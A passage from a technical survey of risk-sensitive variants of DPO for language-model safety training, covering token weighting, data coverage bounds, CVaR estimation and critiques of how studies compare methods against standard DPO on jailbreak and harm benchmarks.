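where $d$ is the difference in harmfulness between the preferred and dispreferred versions of that part, as scored by a judge model. If the reasoning differs by 1 point and the answer by 4, the answer gets 80 per cent of the weight.

The formula can fail in the mixed cases that inspired it. If the preferred response has a much safer answer but slightly worse reasoning, the two differences have opposite signs and the reasoning gets a negative weight. This sensibly reverses the preference for the reasoning, but it also leaves the loss with no lower bound, as in gradient ascent.

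Hu and colleagues tested the models on 20 kinds of jailbreak. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, measured what the models lost:

| Model | Attack success after reasoning training (%) | Standard DPO (%) | AW-DPO (%) | MMLU, DPO (%) | MMLU, AW-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 50.6 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
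| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 41.5 | 54.7 |

The DPO models in this comparison appear to have started from ordinary safety fine-tuning, without the reasoning training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of AW-DPO's weights. Hu and colleagues also compared DPO and AW-DPO on the same data for Llama-3.1-8B and report that AW-DPO was better on both safety and knowledge. The MMLU scores and spreads for DPO are identical to two decimal places on Llama-2 and Mistral, which suggests a copying error.

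TLRS-DPO, from November 2026, goes down to single tokens. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, argue that a few tokens often make a response wrong or unsafe, while DPO's loss adds up all the tokens as if they were equally informative. For each token of the dispreferred response they calculate a risk score $r_t=g(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the token's log-ratio and $g$ turns it into a non-negative number, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. A token counts as high-risk if

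$$r_t\ge m+\kappa\cdot\operatorname{median}_t|r_t-m|,\qquad m=\operatorname{median}_t r_t .$$

The method adds the average risk of these tokens to the standard DPO loss, with a weight that increases during training. If five tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0 and $\kappa=3$, the threshold is 0.5, so the method penalizes only the last token.

"Risk" here means that the trained model assigns a token a higher probability than the reference policy did, not that the token is harmful. If a dangerous word was already likely under the reference policy and training leaves its probability unchanged, its log-ratio is zero and it gets no extra penalty. The penalty mainly stops training from making parts of a bad response more likely than they were under the reference policy.

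The selection can also fail to single out high-risk tokens. DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred responses, so more than half of their tokens may have negative log-ratios. If $g$ replaces these with zero, the median, spread and threshold are all zero, and every token counts as high-risk. The penalty on tokens whose probability has risen is then averaged over the whole response, which makes it much weaker in long responses. A smooth version of $g$, which the paper also allows, avoids this.

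Ji and Wan report that the safety classifier Llama Guard rated 86.8 per cent of TLRS-DPO's responses safe, against 76.2 per cent for standard DPO and 83.6 for the best rival method. The share of unsafe responses was therefore almost half lower than with standard DPO. TLRS-DPO also led on general instructions and mathematics, and its performance fell less than DPO's when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. In a separate test on PKU-SafeRLHF, standard DPO reached 64.8 per cent accuracy, TLRS-DPO without its token scores reached 66.5, and the full method reached 73.1, so the token scores seem to account for most of the gain.

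### The cost of strong suppression

Probability taken from a harmful response may go to needless refusals, to poor text, or to the same harm in different words. The studies measured these costs unevenly:

| Study | Needless refusals | Text quality or general ability | Where the lost probability went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | None reported | None reported | From refusals to compliance |
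| NPO | Sample answers | Accuracy and fluency on TOFU | Sample answers with wrong facts |
| DOOR | XSTest | Commonsense and knowledge tests | Tracked only recorded safe and harmful text |
| B-DPO | None reported | Four general benchmarks | None reported |
| Suan | XSTest and OR-Bench | Helpfulness, knowledge and variety | Tracked only preferred responses |
| AW-DPO | None reported | MMLU | None reported |
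| TLRS-DPO | None reported | Instructions and mathematics | None reported |

B-DPO's tests included XSTest, but only its unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse. DOOR's XSTest results are also difficult to use. Zhao, Cai and colleagues report refusal rates of 41 per cent for the original Llama model, 46 for DPO, 41 for DOOR and 44 for W-DOOR. These rates would be very high for harmless prompts. XSTest has 450 prompts, 200 of them unsafe, so a perfect model would refuse 44 per cent overall. If the reported rates cover all 450 prompts, they are of little use for measuring excessive caution.

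Poor text appeared mostly at extreme settings. Gradient ascent produced gibberish, and in Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, standard DPO's answers became incoherent at $\beta=0.01$. DPO's attack success rate at that setting did not measure safety, because an incoherent answer can be counted as harmless.

The least studied possibility is that the model expresses the same harm in other words. Suppose that in the opening example the responses outside the pair include a rewording of the harmful one, also with a probability of 0.1. If the displaced probability spreads over those responses in proportion to their existing probabilities, the rewording rises to 0.127. The recorded wording becomes 90 per cent less likely, but the total probability of the harm falls only from 0.2 to 0.137. Actual models may do better, because training against one wording often affects similar ones.

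DOOR and AW-DPO have lower attack success rates in tests that judge newly written answers. These tests count a harmful answer however it is worded, so on the prompts tested, the lower rates cannot come from the model rewording the same harm. NPO's loss measures the probability of the recorded harmful text, which can fall even if the model still expresses the same harm in other words.

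## What offline preference data can guarantee about rare harm

An offline loss compares recorded responses, but the trained model can write any text. How far training on the recorded responses controls the model's other responses depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the responses the trained model may produce.

### Measuring coverage

Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the recorded responses came, often the reference policy. The usual measures divide a policy's probability for each response by the probability under $\mu$, then take the largest or the average ratio:

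$$C_{\max}(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\qquad C_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Lower values mean better coverage. Suppose the data come from the reference policy in the earlier three-response example, with probabilities of 0.68 for the plain answer, 0.30 for the excellent one and 0.02 for the harmful one. A policy that never gives the harmful answer and otherwise keeps the same proportions scores 1.02 on both measures. A policy that always gives the harmful answer scores 50. In this example, the data cover safe behaviour well but provide the least information about the harmful behaviour that a developer most wants to rule out.

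Some guarantees require the data to have good coverage of every policy that training could produce, which is called global coverage. Others require good coverage of only one good policy that the trained model should match, which is called single-policy coverage.

### Why the KL penalty may not hold outside the data

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that global coverage is necessary and sufficient for DPO to come close to the best policy. Text practically never meets this condition. If the reference policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and a policy that always writes it has a probability ratio of about $10^{30}$ to the reference policy.

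Their proof that the condition is necessary uses three responses, one of which the reference policy never gives. Let the other two have reference probabilities of 0.5 and equal rewards of 0, and let $\beta=0.1$. If a trained policy gives each of these two a probability of 0.452, their implied rewards are both about −0.01, close to the true value of 0. The difference between them is exactly 0, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the policy gives the third response 9.5 per cent of the time, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

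A language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can be small even when the ratio for some response is very large. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful response from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 and scales all the others down slightly. The KL divergence is only 0.011, because the logarithm of the 100,000-fold increase has a weight of 0.001, the response's new probability. The average ratio under the trained model is about 101.

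RLHF has an advantage here because it samples from the current model, so the KL penalty applies directly to anything new the model begins to write. Song and colleagues show that when the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$, so RLHF needs coverage only of policies within that bound. They also propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which combines DPO with a KL penalty on fresh samples and needs no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent.

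Even the lower figure implies very poor coverage. The average ratio is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about $10^{30}$ for the DPO model and $10^{21}$ for HyPO. These numbers overstate the problem in one respect, because a model can learn about a text from similar texts and the ratio does not account for this.

Sampling during training also helps in practice. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses that were either sampled once at the start (offline) or refreshed during training. On the mathematics benchmark Math500, accuracy was 53.7 per cent offline and 58.9 per cent with a refresh every 100 steps. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate was 53.2 per cent offline and 83.1 per cent with a refresh at every step. An automatic verifier or reward model labelled the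 new responses, so the runs with refreshed responses also had more feedback. The study did not measure harmful output.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) keeps training offline and changes the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, start from how reward errors spread. Let $e$ be the error in the learned reward. If the data come from the reference policy, the average error under another policy satisfies

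$$\mathbb E_\pi|e|=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|e|\Big]\le\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]} .$$

Training on the data keeps the last factor small, so a penalty on $C_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi)$ limits how much the policy can gain from errors in its own reward estimate. $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is twice the chi-squared divergence, $D_{\chi^2}=\frac12\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1)^2]$, plus a constant. In the example of the harmful response that became 100,000 times as likely, the chi-squared divergence is 50.

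The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the reward of those responses cannot be recovered from the policy. Huang and colleagues keep a KL term alongside it to prevent this. The DPO derivation then works as before, with a different link between policy and reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)+\text{a constant for each prompt},\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z .$$

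Standard DPO has $\phi(z)=\log z$. The loss for a pair becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big)$, where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the probability ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The paper also clips the difference to a fixed range.

The extra $z$ matters when a response becomes more likely. If rewards span $R$ points, standard DPO's optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, while χPO's can multiply it by up to about $1+R/\beta$. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Spread over a 50-token response, an elevenfold increase is only about 5 per cent per token, so χPO can be very restrictive unless $\beta$ is small.

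Huang and colleagues illustrate the pessimism with a prompt that has four responses and a dataset of 1,000 training pairs. One response is decent (worth 0.5) and has a reference probability of one half. Two others, one excellent (worth 1) and one bad (worth 0), have probabilities of 1 in 2,000 each. There is a 14 per cent chance that neither of these two appears in the data, and a model may then swap their values. If it does, and $\beta=0.05$, standard DPO gives the bad response 96 per cent of the time. χPO gives it 0.5 per cent of the time and gives the decent response 99 per cent of the time.

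The bad response is still ten times as common as under the reference policy. χPO limits how much the probability of an untested response can increase, but does not reduce it.

χPO also does not suppress answers known to be harmful more than standard DPO does. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$ and the true rewards, the χPO optimum gives the plain, excellent and harmful answers probabilities of 0.584, 0.415 and 0.0007. Standard DPO gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.00024, about a third as much.

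The formal guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\beta$, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

$J$ is average reward, $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, and $V$ is a limit on the implied reward gaps. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the exact optimum of the penalised objective. The bound involves the coverage of $\pi^*$ and of no other policy, so it is a single-policy guarantee. The best $\beta$ depends on that coverage, which is unknown. Huang and colleagues also give a default $\beta$, for which $C_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi^*)$ moves outside the square root.

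The factor $e^{2R}$ grows quickly with the severity of harm. In the three-response example, where rewards span 5 points, the factor is about 22,000. Huang and colleagues consider this exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, whose choice probabilities barely change once a reward gap is large.

### DPO-COV

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, address wrong labels and excessive length as well as poor coverage. For a pair with standard DPO margin $u$, the loss of their method, DPO-COV, is

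$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\omega(|y_w|-|y_l|)+\xi\big)+\lambda\xi-\beta\eta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad \xi\ge0 .$$

The $\omega$ term attributes part of a preference for a longer response to its length. The number $\xi$ estimates label error and is chosen to minimise the loss. It caps the pair's gradient weight at $\lambda$, so a pair that the model ranks very wrongly cannot dominate training.

The last term makes the method pessimistic. Among rewards that fit the labels, it favors those under which the best policy gains least over a baseline policy. This lowers the estimated reward of responses that the baseline rarely gives. If the baseline is the preferred responses in the data, the term becomes supervised training on them, which keeps probability on those responses and leaves less for all others.

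Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall in average reward, after KL and length penalties, falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded pairs. Their coverage coefficient compares reward errors on the best policy's responses with errors on the recorded pairs. The theorem requires the set of possible rewards to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two rewards in it. Language models do not satisfy this condition, and Huang and colleagues had already shown that this kind of pessimism can fail without it.

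The theorem also requires $\lambda\ge\sigma(R)$, which is 0.993 when rewards span 5 points. The experiment used $\lambda=0.7$, which meets this requirement only if rewards span less than 0.85.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a general preference dataset and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4:

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 4.9 |
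| Standard DPO | 6.3 |
| Pessimism only | 5.5 |
| Label-error correction only | 7.0 |
| Length correction only | 7.3 |
| DPO-COV | 7.6 |

Pessimism alone did worse than standard DPO, and length correction alone nearly matched the full method. The results have no error bars and no measure of harm.

### From average reward to CVaR

The guarantees for χPO and DPO-COV both concern average reward. Policies A and B from the first section have the same average but very different CVaR, so a guarantee on the average can hold for either policy.

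In a simple case, a tight enough guarantee on the average would still limit harm. Suppose the trained policy matches a safe one except that, with probability $p$, it gives an answer worth 5 points less. The averages then differ by $5p$, so ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a guarantee tighter than 0.00005. If the error were exactly $1/\sqrt n$, this would take 400 million pairs. The theorems would require many more, because their constants are much larger than 1. In general, a guarantee on the average limits harm even less, because better ordinary answers can offset more harm.

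A more direct approach applies an average-reward guarantee to the shortfall below the CVaR threshold, $(\eta-r)^+$. CVaR divides the average shortfall by $\alpha$, so an error of $\epsilon$ in that average becomes an error of $\epsilon/\alpha$ in CVaR. The approach would also require knowing how severe bad responses are and measuring rewards on the same scale for all prompts, but pairwise labels don't provide either kind of information.

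### How often a rare harm appears in the data

A dataset of 27,000 pairs, about the size of the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K training set, contains 54,000 responses. If these are independent samples from the reference policy, and a particular harm appears in 1 response in 100,000, the dataset would contain 0.54 examples of it on average and have a chance of $e^{-0.54}$, or 58 per cent, of containing none. A 95 per cent chance of at least one example requires about 300,000 responses.

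A dataset with no harmful examples is also weak evidence of safety. If none of 54,000 responses is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a service that writes a million responses a day would produce about 55 harmful ones daily. Robust methods that only reweight observed pairs cannot help, because the data contain no harmful examples to reweight.

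Estimating the size of the tail is harder than finding one example. An estimate of CVaR at level $\alpha$ from $n$ responses rests on about $\alpha n$ of them. Suppose a response can fall at most $L$ below the threshold. The shortfall is positive with probability at most $\alpha$, so its variance is at most $\alpha L^2$. Dividing the average shortfall by $\alpha$ gives a standard error of at most

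$$\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\alpha L^2}{n}}=\frac{L}{\sqrt{\alpha n}} .$$

For a fixed $n$, the limit on the error therefore grows as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. With 54,000 responses:

| $\alpha$ | Responses in the tail | Limit on the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,400 | $0.014L$ |
| 0.01 | 540 | $0.043L$ |
| 0.001 | 54 | $0.14L$ |
| 0.0001 | 5.4 | $0.43L$ |
| 0.00001 | 0.54 | $1.4L$ |

The limit in the last row exceeds the worst possible shortfall, so it guarantees nothing. The table is also a best case, because it assumes a numerical reward for every response and describes the policy that generated the data. An estimate for the trained policy must weight each response by its probability ratio, which increases the error when coverage is poor.

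### Bounds for offline risk-averse learning

Research on reinforcement learning provides guarantees for risk measures from fixed datasets, but those datasets are more informative than preference pairs. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of measures that includes CVaR and entropic risk. Its algorithms subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, and the penalty shrinks as the action appears more often in the data.

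They assume single-policy coverage: $C^*$ is the largest ratio between how often the best risk-averse policy and the data-collecting policy take an action in a given situation. For static CVaR, with $S$ situations, $H$ steps, $K$ recorded attempts and rewards from 0 to 1 at each step, the shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{C^*S}{K}} .$$

The bound for nested CVaR contains the same factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.01$, this factor multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy by 10,000. The simple estimate above grows only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, so a sharper analysis might reduce the amount of data required.

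The bound is of little use for text. If each prompt is a separate situation and a whole response is one action, a dataset with one attempt per prompt has $S=K$. The bound is then at least $1/\alpha$, while the reward cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues also analyse a version in which situations share features, but it too assumes observed rewards.

They also present a lower bound, meant to show how much error any algorithm must make. For CVaR, this bound is zero whenever $\alpha$ is below $1-1/(2H)$, a threshold of at least 0.75, because their hard example differs from an easy one only in a rare high reward, which CVaR ignores. Their analysis therefore leaves open how much error is unavoidable when $\alpha$ is small.

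For entropic risk there is a clearer answer. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, apply the measure at every step and prove that, in the worst case, the data requirement must grow exponentially with risk aversion. If $b$ is $\kappa$ times the largest possible total reward, the lower bound exceeds its risk-neutral value by a factor of

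$$\frac{e^{b}+e^{-b}-2}{b^2} .$$

In the first section, policy B's rewards spanned 100 points. With that range, the factor is 1.1 at $\kappa=0.01$, 5.9 at $\kappa=0.05$ and 220 at $\kappa=0.1$. Entropic risk penalised B's catastrophe heavily only at the two larger settings, so the settings that matter for rare harm can also need much more data. This result, like Wang and colleagues' main results, applies to small sets of situations with known or observed rewards.

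Horwitz and colleagues do work with preferences, in games with a finite set of responses, each with positive probability under the reference policy, and a model that gives the win probability for any pair. They report an offline bound that falls roughly as $1/n$, as in the risk-neutral game, with constants that grow with the degree of risk aversion. They conclude that risk aversion creates no additional bottleneck. This is true of the rate, but the constants could matter more at a small $\alpha$, because an error confined to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of opponents counts $1/\alpha$ times as much in CVaR as in the mean. The bound also concerns risk over opponents, not over the policy's own outputs.

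### Oversampling harmful responses

Developers of safety datasets can deliberately collect examples of rare harms by writing prompts designed to provoke them. If this raises a harm's frequency from 1 response in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the expected number of examples in a dataset of 54,000 responses rises from 0.54 to 540.

Oversampling harmful responses makes up for their rarity in the data without distorting the preferences. Like reweighting whole pairs, it doesn't change the DPO optimum of a sufficiently flexible model, and a real model learns more about the harmful responses. This may explain much of the success of safety training on datasets that would be far too small if harmful responses appeared in them only at their ordinary rate.

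However, CVaR depends on how common each harm is in normal use, which an oversampled dataset no longer shows. Developers can correct for this if they record the sampling rates. In the example, they would weight each harmful response at one thousandth of its share of the dataset, and 540 examples would give the true rate to within about 4 per cent.

Oversampling also changes what χPO's penalty measures. The penalty compares the trained policy with the reference policy, on the assumption that the data were sampled from the reference policy. If the dataset consists mostly of provoked harmful answers, a response that is common under the reference policy can be missing from the data, and χPO would still treat its reward as well known.

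Developers also cannot oversample a harm that nobody has thought of. Suppose a harm with a total rate of 1 in 100,000 has 20 equally common forms, and the dataset covers 19 of them. Removing those 19 completely would lower the rate to 1 in 2 million. But training can also change the probability of responses outside the recorded pairs, and if it makes the missing form 100 times as likely, the total rate rises to 1 in 20,000. Developers could not detect this from the recorded pairs. They would have to test the trained model, and showing at 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 on the prompts tested takes about 300,000 responses without a single case.

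## Results against standard DPO on safety data

None of the experiments described so far shows that a risk-sensitive variant makes rare harms less frequent than well-tuned standard DPO trained on the same safety pairs. Most lack a DPO baseline trained on safety labels, a measure of harm, or a tail statistic. In the table below, a tail statistic is a figure, such as CVaR, for the worst outputs, prompts or groups rather than an overall failure rate. A dash marks missing information.

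| Method | Base model | Training data | Standard DPO baseline | Harm measure | Tail statistic | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO | GPT-2 Large; Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B | IMDb; Anthropic HH | Yes | None | None | 3, in one setting |
| RSA | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Helpfulness labels only | Scores on 83 prompts | Box plots, without DPO | – |
| KL and Wasserstein DPO | GPT-2; Llama 1B to 8B | General preferences | Yes | None | None | – |
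| Dr. DPO | Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic HH | Yes | None | None | – |
| DPO-PRO | Phi-3-mini; Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback; health programme | Yes | None | None | – |
| Group-robust training | Gemma-2B | GlobalOpinionQA | No, IPO | None | Worst-group loss | 5 |
| Opponent risk | Gemma-2 2B | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | No | Wins that require a safer answer | CVaR over prompts | – |
| AOT | Merlinite-7B | UltraFeedback; BeaverTails | Yes | None in main results | None | – |
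| SafeDPO | Alpaca-7B and others | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Yes, three sets of labels | Share of unsafe responses | None | Several, but not for DPO |
| BSO | Qwen2.5-0.5B; Llama-3.2-3B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | No | Share of unsafe responses | None | No repeats reported |
| NPO | Llama-2 chat | TOFU | Yes | None | None | – |
| DOOR, W-DOOR | Llama-3-8B; Gemma-2-2B | Safe and harmful answers | Yes | Attack success | None | – |
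| B-DPO | Qwen2, Mistral, Vicuna (7B) | PKU-SafeRLHF | Yes | Share of safe responses | None | – |
| Suan | Eight models, 7B to 12B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Yes | Attack success | None | – |
| AW-DPO | Llama and Mistral, 3B to 8B | Pairs with written reasoning | Yes | Attack success | None | – |
| TLRS-DPO | – | PKU-SafeRLHF in one test | Yes | Share of safe responses | None | – |
| DPO-COV | A 7B model | General preferences | Yes | None | None | – |

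SafeDPO, DOOR, B-DPO, Suan, AW-DPO and TLRS-DPO were each compared with standard DPO on a measure of harm. All except Suan did better than DPO on most safety tests. But these tests mostly measure common failures, since standard DPO usually gave harmful answers to at least several per cent of prompts.

There is less evidence for methods that use a formal risk measure. Ra-DPO and KL DPO have no results on harm. Zhang and colleagues left standard DPO out of RSA's box plots, and their DPO baseline elsewhere used helpfulness labels. The experiments with opponent risk did not include DPO.

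### Many losses on the same safety pairs

The closest thing to a direct test is an early comparison of preference losses, most of which have no explicit risk measure. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained 11 versions of an instruction-tuned Falcon 11B, an open model from 2024. The training data was 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response always preferred. The classifier Llama Guard 3 then judged answers to about 14,000 harmful prompts and 31,000 adversarial ones, which used tricks such as misleading suffixes and jailbreaks.

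The table gives a selection of the results as percentages, including scores for following instructions (IFEval) and mathematics (MATH).

| Training | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, adversarial prompts | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.6 | 45.6 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| Noise contrastive alignment | 2.0 | 3.5 | 37.1 | 1.5 |
| KTO | 1.3 | 1.1 | 36.3 | 0.1 |
| Standard DPO | 0.70 | 1.04 | 37.3 | 0.4 |
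| AOT, unpaired | 0.17 | 0.31 | 36.0 | 0.5 |
| AOT, paired | 0.19 | 0.16 | 35.1 | 0.1 |
| Robust DPO | 0.14 | 0.06 | 38.7 | 0.2 |
| IPO | 0.13 | 0.07 | 27.4 | 0.5 |

About 320 adversarial prompts succeeded against standard DPO, compared with about 20 against robust DPO (called rDPO in the Dr. DPO experiments). With so many prompts, the difference cannot be due to chance in which prompts were chosen. IPO and both versions of AOT also clearly beat standard DPO on safety.

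However, the robust loss may have won by training harder. If $\epsilon$ is the assumed share of wrong labels and $u$ the standard DPO margin, each pair has the gradient weight

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-u)+\epsilon\,\sigma(u)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

At $\epsilon=0.1$ and $u=5$, the robust DPO weight is 0.13, about 20 times the standard DPO weight of 0.007. As the margin grows further, the robust weight levels off at 0.125 while the standard weight approaches zero. Robust DPO therefore keeps widening the margin on pairs that standard DPO has almost stopped training on. Standard DPO with a smaller $\beta$ or more training steps might have had a similar effect. Alami and colleagues report no search over $\beta$, no measure of drift and no repeated runs.

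Alami and colleagues concluded that safety training reduces general ability, especially in mathematics. The MATH scores are weak evidence for this, because the starting model solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. The decline under IPO is clearer, with the IFEval score falling by more than a quarter. Scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed under any loss function. The researchers preferred noise contrastive alignment as a compromise, although more than three times as many adversarial prompts succeeded against it as against standard DPO. They did not test for needless refusals, so some of the very low failure rates may come from models that refuse too much.

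One of the toxicity tests comes close to measuring a tail statistic. It takes the highest toxicity score among 25 responses to each prompt and averages these maxima over the prompts. This average puts 64 per cent of its weight on the worst 4 per cent of responses to a prompt and 93 per cent on the worst tenth. When models were instructed to be toxic, IPO and robust DPO did best of the 11 losses, with an average maximum of at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a mean toxicity of at most 0.07. But 25 responses are too few to assess very rare harms, because a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear for only 2.5 per cent of prompts.

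### The baseline varies too

Results for standard DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF vary widely between experiments. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) also used the safer response as the preferred one and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. On AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, standard DPO gave safe answers 45.2 per cent of the time with Mistral-7B and 78.3 per cent with Llama-3-8B. In the Falcon experiment, the figure was 99.3 per cent on plain prompts. The starting models, test prompts and training settings all differed. A new method that reached 90 per cent could therefore appear better or worse than standard DPO, depending on which of these baselines it was compared with.

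The same work introduces POET, which puts more emphasis on the first tokens of a response. POET raised Mistral's score from 45.2 to 82.1 per cent without any risk measure. The work's explanation is that safe and unsafe answers usually diverge early, when the model starts to refuse or comply. A token-level risk-sensitive method could make a model safer for the same reason, so a good result would not by itself show that its risk measure helped.

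DPO's results also depend on which pairs it is trained on. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that standard DPO became much safer when trained without pairs whose two responses had the same safety label. However, removing the pairs with two safe responses made the model much less helpful. SafeDPO and BSO discard pairs with two unsafe responses, so a DPO baseline trained on all the pairs differs from them in both data and loss.

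*Safe at the Margins* (2025) compares DPO with KTO for safety in Singlish, an English-based language spoken in Singapore. It describes DPO's role in safety training as underexplored.

### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives standard DPO and the risk-sensitive method the same information about safety. In the SafeDPO experiments, switching standard DPO's labels from helpfulness to safety doubled its share of safe responses. A method with access to safety labels could therefore look risk-averse next to a DPO model trained only for helpfulness, even if its loss function made no difference. If a method uses a separate safety label for each response, the DPO baseline should be able to use those labels too, for example to reorder or filter its pairs.

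SafeDPO's margin has the best evidence by this standard, because adding it to standard DPO removed most of the unsafe responses with the safety comparisons unchanged. The SafeDPO paper does not test whether a different $\beta$ would have had the same effect without the margin.

The methods should also be tuned equally, which is different from giving them the same settings. Zhang and colleagues trained Ra-DPO and its baselines with the same hyperparameters, but Ra-DPO's additional penalty restrains the model more at any given $\beta$. The same value can also have different effects in different losses. At $\beta=0.1$, standard DPO's gradient weight falls to 0.05 when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by about 29. The IPO loss in the Falcon experiment has a parameter with a similar role, and setting it to 0.1 makes the target difference exactly 5.

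Trying more settings for a new method than for its baselines favours the new method. Nguyen and colleagues report results for 13 combinations of BSO's two parameters on Qwen. If 13 models each had a true safety rate of 90 per cent and answered 3,000 prompts once, with independent errors, the best-scoring model would appear about 0.9 percentage points safer than it was. This matters because BSO's best setting on Qwen was only slightly safer than SafeDPO. In the same search, harm penalties of 40 or more made responses less safe than a penalty of 30.

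Comparisons need to account for drift just as carefully, because a method can seem risk-averse just by changing the model less. Suppose the reference policy refuses a dangerous request 98 per cent of the time and complies 2 per cent of the time, and annotators who judge only helpfulness give compliance a reward 3 points higher. At the exact optimum, standard DPO complies 29 per cent of the time with $\beta=1$ and 8 per cent with $\beta=2$. KL DPO with $\tau=1$ has the same optimum as standard DPO with $\beta$ doubled, so at $\beta=1$ it would seem to cut harmful compliance by more than two thirds compared with standard DPO. When annotators judge safety instead, the method that changes the model more looks safer.

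Researchers can avoid both errors by training standard DPO at several values of $\beta$ and plotting its failure rate against its KL divergence from the reference policy. A risk-averse method would have to fall below that curve to count as an improvement. Comparing the methods at one setting each is not enough to establish this, even if their developers recommend those settings.

The comparison also needs to account for refusals, since a model that refused half of all requests at random would halve its failure rate. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, fewer attacks succeeded against SafeDPO than against standard DPO, and SafeDPO also refused fewer harmless prompts. Together these results are better evidence than a low attack rate alone, although SafeDPO's answers were less helpful.

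Response length can also distort results, because a longer answer has more opportunities to include harmful content. In the RSA experiments, the average length of answers to red-teaming prompts was 1,512 for P-SACPO and 822 for the averaged version of RSA. Some of the difference in their harmlessness scores may come from P-SACPO's longer answers rather than its treatment of risk.

### How many responses a test needs

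Even a fair comparison can be too small to say anything about rare harm. If a model gives no harmful answers in $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

A perfect score on the 83 red-teaming prompts used for RSA would still be consistent with a true failure rate of 3.5 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 responses without a failure.

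A model also needs a true failure rate well below 0.1 per cent to have a good chance of passing that test. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, the rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a safe model.

Showing that one method is safer than another takes even more data. The table gives the number of independent responses needed from each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halved failure rate, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal.

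| Failure rate, standard DPO (%) | Failure rate, new method (%) | Responses from each model |
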